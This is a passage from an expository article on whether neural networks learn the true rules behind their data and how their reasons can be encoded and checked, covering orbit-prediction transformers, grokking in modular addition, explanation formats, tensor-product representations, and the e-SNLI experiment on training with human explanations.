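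2. **Noisy inputs.** With continuous coordinates, small errors accumulate as the network builds on its own predictions, and the simulated planet can end up in the sun. Adding random noise to the past positions during training makes the network robust to such errors. Continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than bins at every size of data set tested.
3. **A short memory.** The network sees only the last two positions instead of the last 100.

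The first two changes improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. With 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, $R^2$ rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. For a small time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws imply that

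$$\vec{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec{r}(t) - \vec{r}(t-\Delta t) + \vec{a}(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec{a}$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The two past positions supply everything on the right except $\vec{a}$, so the network has to calculate the pull of gravity or something equivalent. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose the network with the lower error would therefore have picked Kepler's rule over Newton's. Both rules are true of these orbits, and the training labels provide no basis for preferring Newton's, even though it explains Kepler's.

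But Liu and colleagues solved an easier problem. All their planets orbit a star of the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position. In the earlier data the star's mass varied, so a network that remembered only two positions could not have worked, because two positions aren't enough to determine the mass. Their evidence also comes from linear probes, which show that the force can be decoded from the network but not that the network uses it. There is stronger evidence for a simpler system, a transformer trained on oscillators such as a weight on a spring. IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, describes a study that used both correlational and causal tests and found that this transformer computes the matrix exponential, a standard tool for such problems.

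In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the test is at fault, because fine-tuning changes a network and may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They report that a linear probe on the unaltered network recovered the inverse-square pattern, with a correlation above 0.90 on systems outside the training range, but fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. In their repeat of the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. The fine-tuned networks scored well on a supernova simulation that the original networks had failed to learn.

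Both teams could be right, because they tested different claims. The force may be decodable from the original network even if the network doesn't use it when learning something new. The inductive bias probe measures what survives fine-tuning, which an engineer who plans to fine-tune the network needs to know. A physicist who hopes to find an unknown law inside the network would do better to study it unaltered.

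### A network that does contain its rule

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a complete algorithm inside a small transformer. The network did modular addition, which is addition on a clock. With 113 hours on the clock, 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

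The trained network adds $a$ and $b$ in four steps:

1. It places each number on a circle, at the angle $2\pi ka/113$ for $a$, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It does this for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which set how many times the numbers wind around the circle.
2. It combines the two angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$. This gives the point for $a+b$. A full turn changes nothing, so 120 and 7 land on the same point.
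3. For each possible answer $c$, it rotates this point back by the angle for $c$ and takes the cosine of the angle that remains.
4. It adds up the cosines for the five values of $k$, with weights $\alpha_k$, and picks the answer with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct. With a single value of $k$, the correct answer could score only slightly higher than its neighbours, which would score 0.998 if $k=1$. With the network's five values and equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

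This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. The network therefore uses these quantities, and they aren't just decodable from it.

Memorising the training sums fits the labels as well as this algorithm does, so the labels alone didn't lead the network to it. In these experiments, grokking happened only with regularisation, extra pressure during training towards some solutions over others. The main form was weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. The algorithm developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy jumped once weight decay had removed them.

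Later research has found related algorithms in other kinds of networks and for other operations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the idea to other operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a list. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that transformers use a few frequencies while some simpler networks use all of them, and that different training settings produce different circuits. The paper argues that one abstract algorithm underlies these variants.

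Researchers can miss a rule that a network has learned, as happened with modular multiplication. Networks that had learned it seemed to use every frequency at once, a much messier pattern than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the pattern looked messy because it had been analysed with a tool designed for addition, and that with the right tool it is as clean as the one for addition. The network represents each number as a power of a fixed base, which turns multiplication into addition of exponents. On a seven-hour clock, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so $2\times 6$ is $3^5$, which is 5.

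### The same picture from different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that produce practically the same output for every input. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture of a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and a program mutated the networks behind them to produce new ones. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the finished skull, starting from random weights in the same architecture.

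Each unit in these networks also has a value at every pixel, so its activations form a picture too. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units form an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network produces meaningless distortions.

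Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because separate mechanisms handle a single idea such as symmetry, and entangled, because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. Single units might not reveal any order, as with multiplication, so the researchers examined combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised. However, the comparison favours the evolved network in one way, because the skull was whatever that network happened to draw, while the trained network had to fit a picture that another network had made.

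The evidence that language models share this problem is limited. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are harder to find in newer models, but point out that a network can be fractured inside and still answer perfectly.

Gradient descent can produce better-organised networks under the right conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, scored networks by the share of weights they could nudge without making the picture unrecognisable to an AI model. Scores peaked at a number of layers that differed between pictures. Removing units that duplicated others gave some organisation, but standard methods of removing connections produced networks that scored zero with the same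 number of weights left.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), two of whom were also Kumar's co-authors, changed the loss instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalised the first network for activations that were hard to reconstruct. The penalty made the insides of a butterfly-drawing network visibly more regular and helped a transformer learn division on a 97-hour clock. With both the penalty and weight decay, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with weight decay alone, although each step takes more computation.

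Better organisation also seems to help when a network learns something new. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), researchers repeatedly fine-tuned image networks on one rectangle of a picture and measured the damage to the rest, which was smaller in the evolved networks.

### When labels are enough

A network trained on labels is most likely to learn the rule when the rule is the easiest way to fit them. In modular addition, memorising thousands of sums took larger weights than using the trigonometric rule, so weight decay favoured the rule. For orbits, fitting an ellipse worked at least as well as calculating the force, and the network used Newton's law only when its input was limited to too few points to fit an ellipse.

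Some of these remedies require already knowing the rule. Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. A scientist looking for an unknown law could try several memory lengths, but choosing the one that predicted most accurately would have given the wrong length here. Weight decay and the penalty for irregular activations are more promising for unknown rules because they require only the assumption that the rule is compact.

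A network may contain a rule but be unable to state it. The modular addition network can output only one of 113 numbers, so it cannot describe circles or cosines. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm and wrote it down themselves.

A model that can recite the right law may still predict poorly. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of its 450 points, and asked them to estimate the force at the other 440. All three can recite Newton's law, but most of their estimates were poor. The prompt described the numbers only as "outcomes", so the models may not have recognised that the law applied.

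## How could a structured reason be encoded?

Engineers who want a model to state its reasons, which the modular addition network could not do, must choose a format for those reasons. The format limits what the model can express and determines what the engineers can check with the loss.

Take again the 63-year-old man with £4,000 in savings, and suppose that he meets the other four conditions. His age is one correct reason to refuse him, and engineers could encode it in at least five ways:

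| Format | The reason |
|---|---|
| Code from a fixed list | AGE |
| Marked parts of the input | sex: **man**; age: **63** |
| Named concepts and a formula | "old enough" is false; eligible = old enough AND savings within limit AND … |
| Proof | man + aged 63 + age rule → fails the age condition → refused |
| Free text | "Men qualify at 65, and you are 63." |

### A code from a fixed list

Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *TED*, liken training a model to training a new loan officer. A supervisor shows the officer the right decision on each application and gives a reason, such as "insufficient salary". TED, short for Teaching Explanations for Decisions, likewise adds a reason to every training case. The simplest version joins the answer and the reason into one combined class:

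| Applicant | Answer | Reason | Combined class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 70 who meets every condition | Grant | All met | Grant: all met |
| Man of 63, otherwise eligible | Refuse | Age | Refuse: age |
| Woman of 40, otherwise eligible | Refuse | Age | Refuse: age |
| Man of 70 with £4,000, otherwise eligible | Refuse | Savings | Refuse: savings |

Any ordinary classifier can learn these classes. A small program then splits a prediction such as "Refuse: age" back into an answer and a reason. With one code per condition, the benefit needs seven classes, one for granting and six for refusing.

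Splitting refusals by reason can lead to the less probable answer being chosen when the classifier is unsure. Suppose it gives "Grant: all met" a probability of 40%, "Refuse: age" 35% and "Refuse: savings" 25%. The most probable class is the grant, even though the refusal classes total 60%. Adding up the refusal probabilities before choosing an answer would fix this.

The designer must also decide which code to use when an applicant fails two conditions. In a follow-up study, *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) ranked the conditions and used the code for the first one that failed. The alternative is a code for every combination, which for six conditions means 63 refusal codes. They tried lists of more than 30 codes on loan applications. Random forest classifiers still got nearly every code right, but two other types of classifier became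 unstable, and their average accuracy on the reasons sometimes fell to 50%.

Codes are easy to score, because each one is either right or wrong. Hind, Wei and colleagues trained a small network to choose moves in tic-tac-toe and to label each move's reason as a win, a block, a threat or none of these. It gave both the right move and the right reason in 96.3% of test positions. It also chose the right move slightly more often than a network trained without reasons (97.4% against 96.5%), but the test had only about 452 positions, so the difference is about four positions.

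The classifier gave the right reason for 99.4% of loan applications, but the researchers had generated the reasons with two simple rules and changed any repayment labels that disagreed with the rules. The result shows that a classifier can learn codes that follow simple logic, though a real loan officer's reasons may be less tidy. The follow-up study also used rule-generated reasons, which weakens its most practical finding, that accuracy fell only slightly when 90% of the training cases had no reason attached and a separate model filled in the missing ones.

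A fixed list lets an auditor read every reason the model could give. But the code AGE doesn't include the number 65, and a model can't use it to work out when the man will qualify. A code can contain even less information. In one experiment in Codella, Hind and colleagues' *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (2018), a person without medical expertise sorted pictures of skin lesions into 47 groups, and each picture's group served as its explanation.

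Codella and colleagues acknowledge that the method is meant to copy a person's reasoning and does not examine the model's. Training on the codes does encourage a network to use age, since it would often give the wrong code otherwise. But the code is only a second label, and a model can get it right for the wrong reason, just as it can with the first label.

### Marked parts of the input

A person who labels a document can also highlight the words that support the label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, tried this with film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. One of the researchers highlighted phrases in 1,800 reviews, an average of 8.55 per review.

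They used the highlights to make extra training examples. Deleting a highlighted phrase from a positive review should leave a model less sure that the review is positive. For a model that scores a review $x$ by a weighted sum $w\cdot x$, and a copy $v$ with one phrase deleted, they required

$$w\cdot x - w\cdot v \geq \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest acceptable drop. They allowed exceptions at a cost, and reversed the signs for negative reviews. With the full training set, accuracy on 200 test reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

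Highlighting takes fairly little extra effort because the annotator has to read the review anyway. Three of four annotators took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to give the label and highlight phrases as to give only the label. The fourth took about 4.5 times as long.

Scoring is harder, because people choose different phrases. Individual annotators averaged between 5 and 11 phrases per review. When one annotator marked a phrase, at least one other had marked an overlapping phrase 76–91% of the time, but any particular pair agreed less. Two annotators used some of the same phrases to support opposite labels, including one about a film coming together "even with its numerous flaws".

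A model can also learn to highlight without any human highlights. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. A selector reads the whole review and picks some words, and a predictor uses only those words to predict the rating. If $z_t$ is 1 when the selector picks word $t$ and 0 otherwise, the cost is

$$\|\text{prediction}(z,x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1\sum_t z_t + \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

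The first term penalises a wrong rating, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises scattered ones. Consider the phrase "a man of 63 applied". Picking "man of 63" takes three words and two switches between picking and skipping, while picking only "man" and "63" takes two words and four switches. If each word and each switch adds 0.01 to the penalty, picking "man of 63" gives the lower penalty (0.05 against 0.06).

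To train the selector, the researchers drew sample selections and made those with low loss more likely. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that training both networks at once from ratings alone is hard. Even so, for ratings of a beer's appearance, the better version of the selector picked 14% of the words, and 96% of its picks came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance. Precision was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. According to *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the method performed about as well as using the full text while usually keeping no more than 30% of it.

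The predictor never receives the other words, so they can't affect the rating directly. The selected words are therefore closer to what drives the rating than a human highlight would be. But the selector processes the whole review, and it could in principle encode its own rating in what it selects, for example by picking a comma in good reviews and a full stop in bad ones. The penalty on length would even favour this. Comparing the selected words with human highlights would reveal the problem even when prediction error is low.

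Marking can't express a rule. The marked words "man" and "63" don't show whether the man is too young or too old, or where the limit is. Marking also has trouble with missing facts, because if an application omits any record of contributions, there is nothing to mark.

### Named concepts and a formula

Engineers can also train a network to output named concepts, such as "old enough" and "savings within limit", and then look for a logical formula that connects them to the decision. Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, in *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning*, place a second, small network on top of the first one's outputs and turn it into a formula in three steps:

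1. They remove the weakest connections, a few at a time with more training in between, until each unit has only a few inputs, such as two.
2. They round each unit's output to 0 or 1 for every combination of inputs.
3. They read the resulting truth table as a logical expression and combine the expressions of all the units.

A unit with two inputs might give these outputs:

| Old enough | Savings within limit | Output | Rounded |
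|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The rounded column is the truth table of "old enough AND savings within limit", and five such units could combine all six conditions. The pruning matters because a truth table doubles in size with every input, from four rows for two inputs to more than a million for 20.

A formula can express any combination of AND, OR and NOT over the named concepts, and a program can compare it with the true rule. However, the formula doesn't show how each concept is computed. The number 65 would be hidden inside the unit for "old enough", although a tester could find it by varying the applicant's age. Labelling also takes more work, because each training case may need six concept labels as well as the decision.

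The formula may also differ from what drives the decision. Rounding 0.4 down to 0 discards information that the network may use. In the design of Ciravegna and colleagues, the first network can also compute the decision directly from the raw input, and the small network only learns how that decision relates to the other outputs. Engineers can prevent this with a concept bottleneck, which makes the decision depend only on the concepts. Even then, the exact values of the concept units can carry extra information. Outputs of 0.93 and 0.97 both mean "old enough", but a later layer could treat them differently.

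Researchers can also add the concepts after training. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, started with three networks that recognised types of toy-like trains in pictures with about 99% accuracy. They used 800 labelled pictures per concept to train small classifiers that detect concepts such as "has a passenger car" from each network's activations. A logic program combined the detected concepts with an ontology, a list of definitions and rules about trains. If the classifiers find a passenger car and a reinforced car, for example, the rules imply that the picture shows a war train, and therefore a type A train. The justification is a smallest set of rules that leads from the detected concepts to the network's answer.

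These classifiers are probes, so they show only that a concept is decodable. One of them could detect long trains in a network whose task didn't depend on length, because most trains of the type the network had learned to recognize happened to be long. The logic program, not the network, supplies the chain of reasoning. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare this to a person who grasps a fact about geometry and later learns to explain it with coordinates. The explanation probably won't match the person's original thinking, but they consider a meaningful and plausible explanation often good enough. That is enough for teaching geometry, but finding out whether a benefits model uses age requires an explanation that matches how the model reached its answer.

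### A proof written as text

A proof shows how the facts and rules lead to the answer. Suppose we number the relevant ones:

- F1: The applicant is a man.
- F2: The applicant is 63.
- F3: The applicant has £4,000 in savings.
- R1: A man under 65 fails the age condition.
- R2: Anyone with more than £3,000 fails the savings condition.
- R3: Anyone who fails a condition is refused.

The proof is a tree with the refusal at the root and the facts and rules as leaves. A language model can write it as a single line of text:

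F1 & F2 & R1 → C1: he fails the age condition; C1 & R3 → he is refused.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi and Clark, 2021) trained a language model to produce proofs of this kind from small sets of facts and rules in English. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to school science questions with EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 trees that trained annotators built by hand.

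A program can generate made-up rules and their proofs in any quantity, but a person has to work out each science tree from general knowledge. Proofs from formal rules are also easier to score, because a program can check every step. EntailmentBank scores a proof by comparing its leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions with those of the annotators' tree, which can penalise a good proof. For example, the line "F3 & R2 → C1: he fails the savings condition; C1 & R3 → he is refused" is just as valid as the one above, but it would not match if the annotator had chosen age.

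A proof is the only format so far that shows the intermediate conclusions and what each one depends on. If parliament changes R1, we can see which conclusions to recheck. But proofs suit cases where the premises guarantee the conclusion, so they are poorly suited to the reasons of a doctor who weighs several uncertain signs against each other.

A proof can be valid without reflecting what led the model to its answer. One version of ProofWriter makes this mismatch less likely by deriving one conclusion at a time, adding it to the list of facts and repeating. The final proof records steps the model took, but it doesn't show how the model computed each one.

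### Free text

Free text can express everything the other formats can, along with exceptions, doubts and comparisons. Anyone who can explain a decision can do so in free text, though writing a sentence takes more effort than choosing a code.

Explanations written as sentences are difficult to score. Suppose the reference explanation is "Men qualify at 65, and you are 63." The false sentence "Men qualify at 60, and you are 63" matches it in seven of eight words, while the true sentence "You are two years too young" shares only two words with it. A score based on matching words would rank the false sentence higher. The usual training loss has a similar weakness because it rewards the model for predicting the exact words of the reference. Even short reasons have this problem. Hind, Wei and colleagues warn that annotators may write both "insufficient salary" and "salary too low", which a program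 would treat as different codes.

People or other language models can judge the meaning instead, but then the score depends on what the judge finds convincing. Free text also makes it easy to leave things out, because a letter can still read well without a premise that a proof would need to pass a formal check.

### The demand for structure

All of these formats concern the output. To produce "his age supports the refusal", a network must also represent in its activations which item supports which. It isn't obvious how a vector, which is a list of numbers, can hold that structure.

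The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued this point in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts are built from symbols, because the two thoughts then have the same parts in a different arrangement, and the mind applies rules that depend on the arrangement. A network that only activates units for "John", "loves" and "the girl" is in the same state for both thoughts.

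They used this to pose a dilemma. If a network has no structured representations, we can't use it to explain why the two abilities occur together. If it does have them, it is just one way of building a symbol system, and the explanation comes from the symbols. The dilemma holds only if structured representations in a network would work just like ordinary symbols.

A small example shows the problem in numbers. Let $A$ stand for "he is 63" and $B$ for "he is ineligible", with the vectors

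$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The simplest way to store both is to add them, which gives $(4,3)$. But $A+B$ equals $B+A$, so the sum is the same for "A supports B" and "B supports A". Adding a third vector for "supports" doesn't help, because it would change both sums equally.

### Multiplying items by roles

Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in a 1990 paper on tensor products. Each role also gets a vector, and the network multiplies every number in an item by every number in its role. Let the role of supporter be $r=(1,0)$ and the role of supported be $s=(0,1)$. Each item then gives a small grid of four numbers, and adding the grids gives

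$$\text{A supports B:}\quad A\otimes r + B\otimes s = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{B supports A:}\quad B\otimes r + A\otimes s = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two claims now look different. To find out what does the supporting, we multiply the grid by the role vector $r$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=A$$

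With these roles, the grid just lists the two items side by side. Other roles mix them. If $r=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $s=(0.8,\,-0.6)$, "A supports B" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Neither item is visible in any row or column, but multiplying by $r$ still gives exactly $(1,2)$. The part of the grid that belongs to $s$ cancels out because the two roles are perpendicular, and the answer has the right scale because $r$ has length 1. If the roles were not quite perpendicular, a small multiple of $B$ would be added to the answer.

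The drawback is the grid's size. An item and a role with $d$ numbers each give a grid of $d^2$ numbers. Reasons can nest, as in "the regulation supports the claim that his age supports the refusal". The whole grid for the inner claim then has to fill a role, which takes $d^3$ numbers. With 100 numbers per vector, a simple claim needs 10,000 numbers, one level of nesting needs a million, and two levels need 100 million.

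Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in the same year that the method doesn't meet the original demand. When someone writes the sentence "John loves the girl", the word "John" is physically there and can affect what happens next. In the mixed grid above, $A$ is only something we can calculate. It still affects what happens next if a later layer multiplies the grid by $r$ and acts on the result. But Fodor and McLaughlin also wanted to know why minds *have* to be systematic, and nothing forces a network to use tensor products.

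### Compressing the product

Tony Plate, in *Holographic Reduced Representations* (1995), kept the vectors the same size by replacing the grid with circular convolution. For two vectors of $n$ numbers, numbered from 0, it is

$$(a\circledast b)_j=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}a_k\,b_{(j-k)\bmod n}$$

This amounts to adding up the diagonals of the grid, with each diagonal wrapping around at the edge. For two numbers it gives

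$$(a_0,a_1)\circledast(b_0,b_1)=(a_0b_0+a_1b_1,\;a_0b_1+a_1b_0)$$

With the roles $r=(1,0)$ and $s=(0,1)$, "A supports B" becomes $(1,2)+(1,3)=(2,5)$, and "B supports A" becomes $(3,1)+(2,1)=(5,2)$. The two claims still have different encodings, but each takes two numbers instead of four. A nested claim would also fit in two numbers.

We recover the supporter by applying an approximate inverse of its role, but the result is noisy. In this tiny example the inverse of $r$ is $r$ itself, and we get $(2,5)$ instead of $A=(1,2)$. The difference, $(1,3)$, is what remains of $B$. The network must therefore compare the result with a list of known items. The vector $(2,5)$ points almost in the same direction as $A$ (cosine similarity about 0.997) and less closely in the direction of $B$ (0.65), so the comparison picks $A$.

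With only two numbers, this is partly luck. Plate used long random vectors, because these are nearly perpendicular and the leftovers act like random noise. For vectors of $n$ numbers and length about 1, the noise in each comparison is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of stored pairs. With 1,000 numbers and 10 pairs, the noise is about 0.1, compared with a signal of about 1. With 1,000 pairs, the noise would be as large as the signal. Nesting adds more noise, since recovering an inner item means inverting several roles in a row. A network can reduce the noise by recovering one part of the structure at a time and replacing it with the closest known item before going further.

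### Treating neurons as reasons

While Smolensky and Plate designed vectors that a network could use, Hornischer and Leitgeb describe the neurons of an existing network as reasons. Their theory starts with a set of possible situations, which in practice are sample inputs with their labels. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. A reason is a vector with one number per situation, which measures how strongly the reason favours that situation as the actual one. Two reasons combine by addition, much like physical forces.

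To get a neuron's vector, they run the network on each sample and write down the neuron's activation. Suppose the samples are four applicants:

| Applicant | Refused? | Activation $x$ | $e^x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 7.39 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 2.72 |
| 3 | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | No | −1 | 0.37 |

Someone who has no idea which of the four is in question gives each a probability of 1/4. The theory updates these probabilities by multiplying each one by $e^x$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. The probability of "refused" rises from 50% to $10.11/11.48$, or 88%. The strength of the reason for a proposition is half the logarithm of the change in its odds:

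$$\text{strength}=\frac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}\right)$$

The odds of refusal rise from 1 to 7.39, so this neuron supports "refused" with a strength of 1. Hornischer and Leitgeb define the elementary reason for a proposition as a vector with +1 wherever the proposition is true and −1 wherever it is false, and the factor of one half sets the scale so that its strength is always exactly 1. The same neuron can support several propositions to different degrees and count against others.

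They tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using 1,024 samples. For a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in a 128-neuron layer that counted most strongly against it, and replaced each activation with the neuron's average minus three times its current value. For every digit except 1, this always changed the network's answer. But they didn't compare this with changing 20 random neurons, so part of the effect may come from the size of the disruption. In a harder test, they tried to push the network towards a particular digit by changing the neurons that support it. This worked about 60% of the time for most digits, which random changes would be unlikely to achieve.

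They also added the strength of the reasons to the loss, so that training would make each output neuron a stronger reason for its own digit. Accuracy stayed above 99%, and the network was better at classifying images altered to fool it. At one level of alteration it got 78.6% right, compared with 69.9% for an ordinary network. Another version of the loss raised the success rate of the harder test to well above 90% for every digit except 2, but it didn't help with altered images. Better reasons, in their sense, therefore don't reliably make a network more robust.

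In a small language model, researchers found the neurons that most strongly supported "this review is positive" or "this review is negative". Changing ten of them in the last layer reversed about 98% of the model's correct classifications. When the model wrote freely about the film *Titanic*, strengthening the positive neurons produced enthusiastic praise. When the negative neurons were strengthened instead, the printed example was a vague, rambling sentence, although a sentiment score over 100 attempts became more negative.

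The interventions are reasonable evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but the strengths come from correlations in the sample. If most of the young applicants also had large savings, a neuron that responded only to savings would appear to support "he is too young". Although the method is based on a formal theory of reasons, it doesn't find structured reasons. For any single applicant, a neuron holds one number, and its vector exists only in the researchers' records. The researchers describe a group of neurons by adding the neurons' vectors, so the description doesn't record which neuron influenced which, just as $A+B$ doesn't record which claim supports the other. Hornischer and Leitgeb leave open whether the connections between neurons could give a readable network of reasons.

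### How language models keep track of roles

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each word or word fragment, so it doesn't have to fit a whole sentence into one vector. The vectors for later words can include information from all the earlier ones. The transformer still has to record which items belong together, such as Ann and pie in "Ann loves pie and Tim loves jam".

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models track which items belong together using something like matching tags. The model adds one tag vector to both "Ann" and "pie" and a different one to both "Tim" and "jam". When the researchers swapped the tags, the models' answers swapped too. Addition is enough here because the items stay in separate places instead of being combined into a single sum, where they could be confused.

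The more recent *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine language models on ten tasks of this kind. To answer "Who loves pie?", the models partly relied on position, looking up the name in the first pair because pie was in the first pair. This became unreliable in the middle of long lists, so the models supplemented it with two other methods, one that finds the name through the word "pie" and another that uses a direct pointer to the name. These findings support the view that language models can represent who stands in which relation to what, but through several imperfect methods rather than one general scheme like Smolensky's. The tasks involve lists of simple groups, so they are weak evidence about nested reasons.

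### Writing one step at a time

A language model can avoid much of the nesting by writing down intermediate conclusions, because everything it writes becomes part of its input. To write the proof about the applicant's age, it first combines F1, F2 and R1. Once it has written "C1: he fails the age condition", it can treat C1 as given and combine it with R3, so it never needs one vector that contains the entire tree.

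The saving grows with the length of the proof. If every step combines at most three statements, a 50-step proof never has to combine more statements at once than a two-step proof. A tensor product for 50 levels of nesting would be impossibly large, and 50 nested convolutions would be mostly noise.

A model that writes out its steps still has to find the right statements in a long text and keep track of their roles within each step. It also has to choose a useful next step, which may require some idea of where the proof is going. A mistake in C1 will affect every conclusion that depends on it.

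The order of writing also matters. If the model works out C1 and then derives the refusal from it, the written reason could influence the answer. If it begins its letter with "Your application is refused" and explains afterwards, it chose the answer before writing any of the explanation.

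## Does training on human explanations teach a model its own reasons?

Training a model on human explanations teaches it to write what people would write about a case. Experiments show that this text often does not match how the model reached its answer.

### Training on answers and explanations together

In the usual method, annotators see a case with its correct answer and write down why the answer is correct. Engineers then train a model to produce both the answer $y$ and the explanation $e$ for a case $x$. The loss is a weighted sum:

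$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy for the answer. The second sums the cross-entropy over every word of the explanation, so it is usually much larger. If the model gives each correct word a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 for a one-word answer and 6.9 for a ten-word explanation. Engineers choose $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, to balance the two terms.

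Codella and colleagues describe the aim as learning the probability of the answer and explanation together, which they split into two factors. The rules of probability also allow the opposite split:

$$p(y,e\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid x,y)=p(e\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,e)$$

The first split corresponds to answering and then explaining, and the second to explaining and then answering. The two are mathematically equal, but a model that answers first works differently from one that explains first.

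An explanation written after the answer cannot affect it, although training on explanations may have changed the weights that produced the answer. An explanation written first can influence the answer, and the model has to rely on it if it sees nothing else. If the model also sees the original case, it can answer from the case without using the explanation.

### The e-SNLI experiment

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) tried both orders, answer first and explanation first, on about 570,000 sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The correct answer is "contradiction", and the annotator explained that holding a stick means using your hands.

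More than 6,000 crowd workers wrote the explanations. They first highlighted the words that mattered and then had to use at least half of them in a sentence. The researchers checked a sample of 1,000 and found an error rate of just under 10%.

There was good reason to hope that explanations would discourage shortcuts. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair still got 66% of the answers right, because some words are much more common with one answer than another. "Sleeping", for example, appears mostly in contradictions. But a network that saw only the second sentence got just 7% or so of the explanations right. This suggests that a network usually needs both sentences to write a correct explanation, even when it can guess the answer from one.

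The main results were:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 84.0% | – |
| Answer first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

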